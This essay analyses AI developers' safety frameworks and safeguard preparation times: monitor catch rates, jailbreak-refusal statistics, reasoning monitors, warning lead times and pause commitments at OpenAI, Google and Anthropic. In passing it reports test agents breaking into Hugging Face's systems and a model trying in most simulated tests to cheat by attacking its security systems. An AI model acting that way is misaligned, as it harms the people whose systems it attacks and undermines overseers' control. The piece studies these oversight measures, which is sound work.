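Most of the preparation came before the notice. OpenAI had installed early versions of its monitors on o3 and other models that it considered below High, and a committee of its board had reviewed the approach. The company used these early runs to improve the monitors and correct problems in how its human reviewers worked. It also needed suitable people to attack the safeguards. Most expert testers could not judge whether an answer about biology was dangerous, and most biologists did not know how to trick a model, so OpenAI paired them for the most sophisticated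 tests.

Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) quotes an OpenAI official as saying the company needed "near perfection". The two monitors for ChatGPT agent fell short of that, with separate catch rates of 96% and 84%. If both must succeed for OpenAI to block an answer, their combined catch rate is 0.96 × 0.84, or about 81%.

A miss rate of 19% may be tolerable if an attacker needs many answers. Teran, in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, notes that OpenAI expected creating a weapon to take weeks or months of contact with the model, so it looked for patterns of misuse as well as single questions. The chance of getting five dangerous answers in a row would be 0.19⁵, or about 1 in 4,000, if misses were independent, but they probably aren't, because a trick that works once is likely to work again. Teran, who advises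 the security nonprofit NTI, praised OpenAI's precautions but considered it an open question how well they would resist such tricks.

Google had its main safeguards in place when it announced the weapons alert for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August. It already protected model weights at the level its framework required for the CCL itself, which was the second of five on a scale by the research organisation RAND. Google had also prepared a safety case, a written argument that the safeguards addressed the risks it had identified, and an internal council had reviewed it before launch. The safeguards included limits on how quickly a user could send requests, which slowed the extraction of information and gave the monitors more time.

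Google needed less time partly because it aimed for a lower level of security. Anthropic's ASL-3 covers attacks by organised criminals and corporate spies, whereas RAND's second level, Google's target, is mainly meant to stop opportunistic attacks. A company can shorten its preparation by choosing a lower security level, so being ready on time is weak evidence that its safeguards are strong enough.

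### The 25 days before Astra's designation

OpenAI had less time to prepare safeguards for the Critical level in cybersecurity, because its framework requires them while a model at that level is still in development. It had already paused certain training runs for two weeks, including some for Astra, after AI agents it was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Astra was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI improved its isolation, network controls and monitoring during the pause, then resumed smaller-scale work.

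On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical and paused any internal activity with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, including training and tests. The monitors read the model's written reasoning and could call in the security team to interrupt risky activity.

On 28 August, OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra that it had held back since the earlier pause, but it kept some smaller experiments on hold. The restart came 21 days after the August announcement and four days before the company's firm finding that Astra met the Critical risk level.

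OpenAI had to protect against two dangers: people using Astra to attack others, and Astra taking unauthorised actions itself. Its main results were:

- Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%.
- In simulated hacking tests that offered the model a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of cases. Astra never tried.
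- For accounts it considered higher risk, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests and monitored behaviour across several conversations.
- OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

OpenAI took longer than 25 days to make these large improvements. It had strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February and had added new classifiers for GPT-5.6. The work was still unfinished two days before release, when OpenAI was running a new round of attacks on the safeguards. OpenAI also expected the safeguards to interrupt more legitimate work than it ultimately wanted.

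Restricting access was probably the most useful measure for a company short of time. It takes far less time than training a reliable classifier, and it reduces the harm if the classifier fails. But it does little about the risk of a model acting without permission inside the company, so monitoring training mattered more at Critical than at High.

### What a warning is worth

A warning's lead time is the number of days from the warning to the crossing. A warning is early enough if the remaining work on safeguards takes no longer than that. The gap between two designations differs from lead time because it starts when a developer announces the lower level, which may be months before the warning of the next one, and ends with an announcement that may come after the crossing.

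Lead times and crossing dates are known only as ranges. The table is based on the assumptions that each model crossed its threshold at some point and that the developer was right about the last model it judged to be below the threshold.

| Warning | Possible dates of the crossing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 24 February 2025 | 24 February to 22 May 2025 | 0 to 87 days |
| OpenAI, biology, 25 February 2025 | 16 April to 17 July 2025 | 50 to 142 days |
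| OpenAI, biology, 18 June 2025 | 16 April to 17 July 2025 | At most 29 days; up to 63 days late |
| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity, 7 August 2026 | By 1 September 2026 | At most 25 days, and probably none |

If the crossing in biology was equally likely on any day in its range, there was a 68% chance (63 ÷ 92) that it came before the June notice. Even if it did, OpenAI's rules for High apply at release, so the company could have held back a High model until the safeguards were ready. It would still have needed to protect the weights.

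The Critical level requires safeguards during development, so a late warning is more dangerous. OpenAI issued its warning in August because tests of Astra had already shown major advances. The model probably had most of the relevant abilities by then, and OpenAI needed the 25 days mainly to confirm them. To be useful, the warning would have had to be based on an earlier model.

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic tried to guarantee such a warning with a sixfold buffer below the danger level and a test at every fourfold increase in effective compute. In the worst case, a model would pass the warning point just after one test and be at almost four times that level by the next, leaving a factor of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 before the danger level. At the growth rate used earlier, effective compute would grow by that factor in log 1.5 ÷ log 11.8 = 0.16 years, or about 60 days, compared with 265 days for the full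 buffer.

The policy also required tests every three months, which would have left about 174 days (265 − 91) if progress were smooth. But a large training run can add compute much faster than the yearly average, so the real margin could have been smaller. Even 265 days is less than half of the 611 days that Anthropic spent on ASL-3. Anthropic could have used the buffer to decide when to finish its safeguards, but it had to begin them earlier.

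False alarms can also lead developers to add safeguards they don't need. Google may have done this with Deep Think, which turned out to be below the weapons CCL. That seems a small problem compared with adding safeguards too late, and Google could reuse the extra safeguards on later models.

### Do safeguards carry over to the next level?

Planning one level at a time works only if each level lasts long enough to prepare for the next. Suppose preparation takes 611 days, as it did for ASL-3, and a developer reaches a new level every 208 days, the gap between High and Critical in cybersecurity. The developer would then have to prepare for about three levels at once (611 ÷ 208 = 2.9). It would have to start on the highest of them before it had reached the other two and could learn from them. The example combines figures from two companies and two kinds of risk, so it only illustrates the problem.

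Developers also build on existing safeguards, whereas the calculation assumes that they start afresh at each level. Anthropic's 2023 policy made its measures cumulative, and the ASL-3 controls added to those of ASL-2. The limits on outgoing data were also a step towards keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, which Anthropic thought it might eventually need. OpenAI improved the same layers of cyber protection from February to September. According to GovAI, Anthropic's 2026 policy keeps at least the ASL-3 protections in place at its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever competitors do.

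If a share *c* of the work carries over, preparing for the next level takes (1 − *c*) × 611 days. For the preparation to fit into 208 days, *c* must be at least 1 − 208 ÷ 611, or 66%. That much carryover is plausible when the next level needs a better version of the same defence, such as a classifier that is harder to trick.

It is much less plausible when the next level brings a new opponent. ASL-3 security deliberately left out protection against state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, whereas ASL-4 security would have had to withstand them. Amodei also expected that arguing a model was safe at ASL-4 would require a detailed understanding of what happens inside it. More misuse filters would not provide that understanding. Astra is an intermediate case, because OpenAI could build on its filters against hackers but needed much stronger controls on the model's own actions.

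Short intervals are therefore most dangerous when the missing safeguard depends on research. Engineers can often install known security controls faster, and a company can restrict access in the meantime. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed similar temporary measures, such as blocking some answers or moving weights to an isolated network. But a company that does not yet know how to show that a model is safe cannot count on learning how within 208 days.

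The remaining option is to lengthen the interval by pausing, which was the central safeguard in Anthropic's original plan. In 2023 the company promised to manage its finances so it could afford to stop training if its protections fell behind. Its 2026 policy turned some of its commitments into recommendations for the whole industry, though Anthropic can still choose to pause.

In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post by Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky, one critic called this change a broken promise that people had based career decisions on. Karnofsky replied that people should expect a new kind of risk policy to change dramatically, and that the case for such commitments had always depended on governments turning them into rules. That may be a fair account of the original hope, but a company planning one level at a time needs some way to stop when a level arrives early,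 and outsiders have much less assurance that it will stop if the pause is optional.
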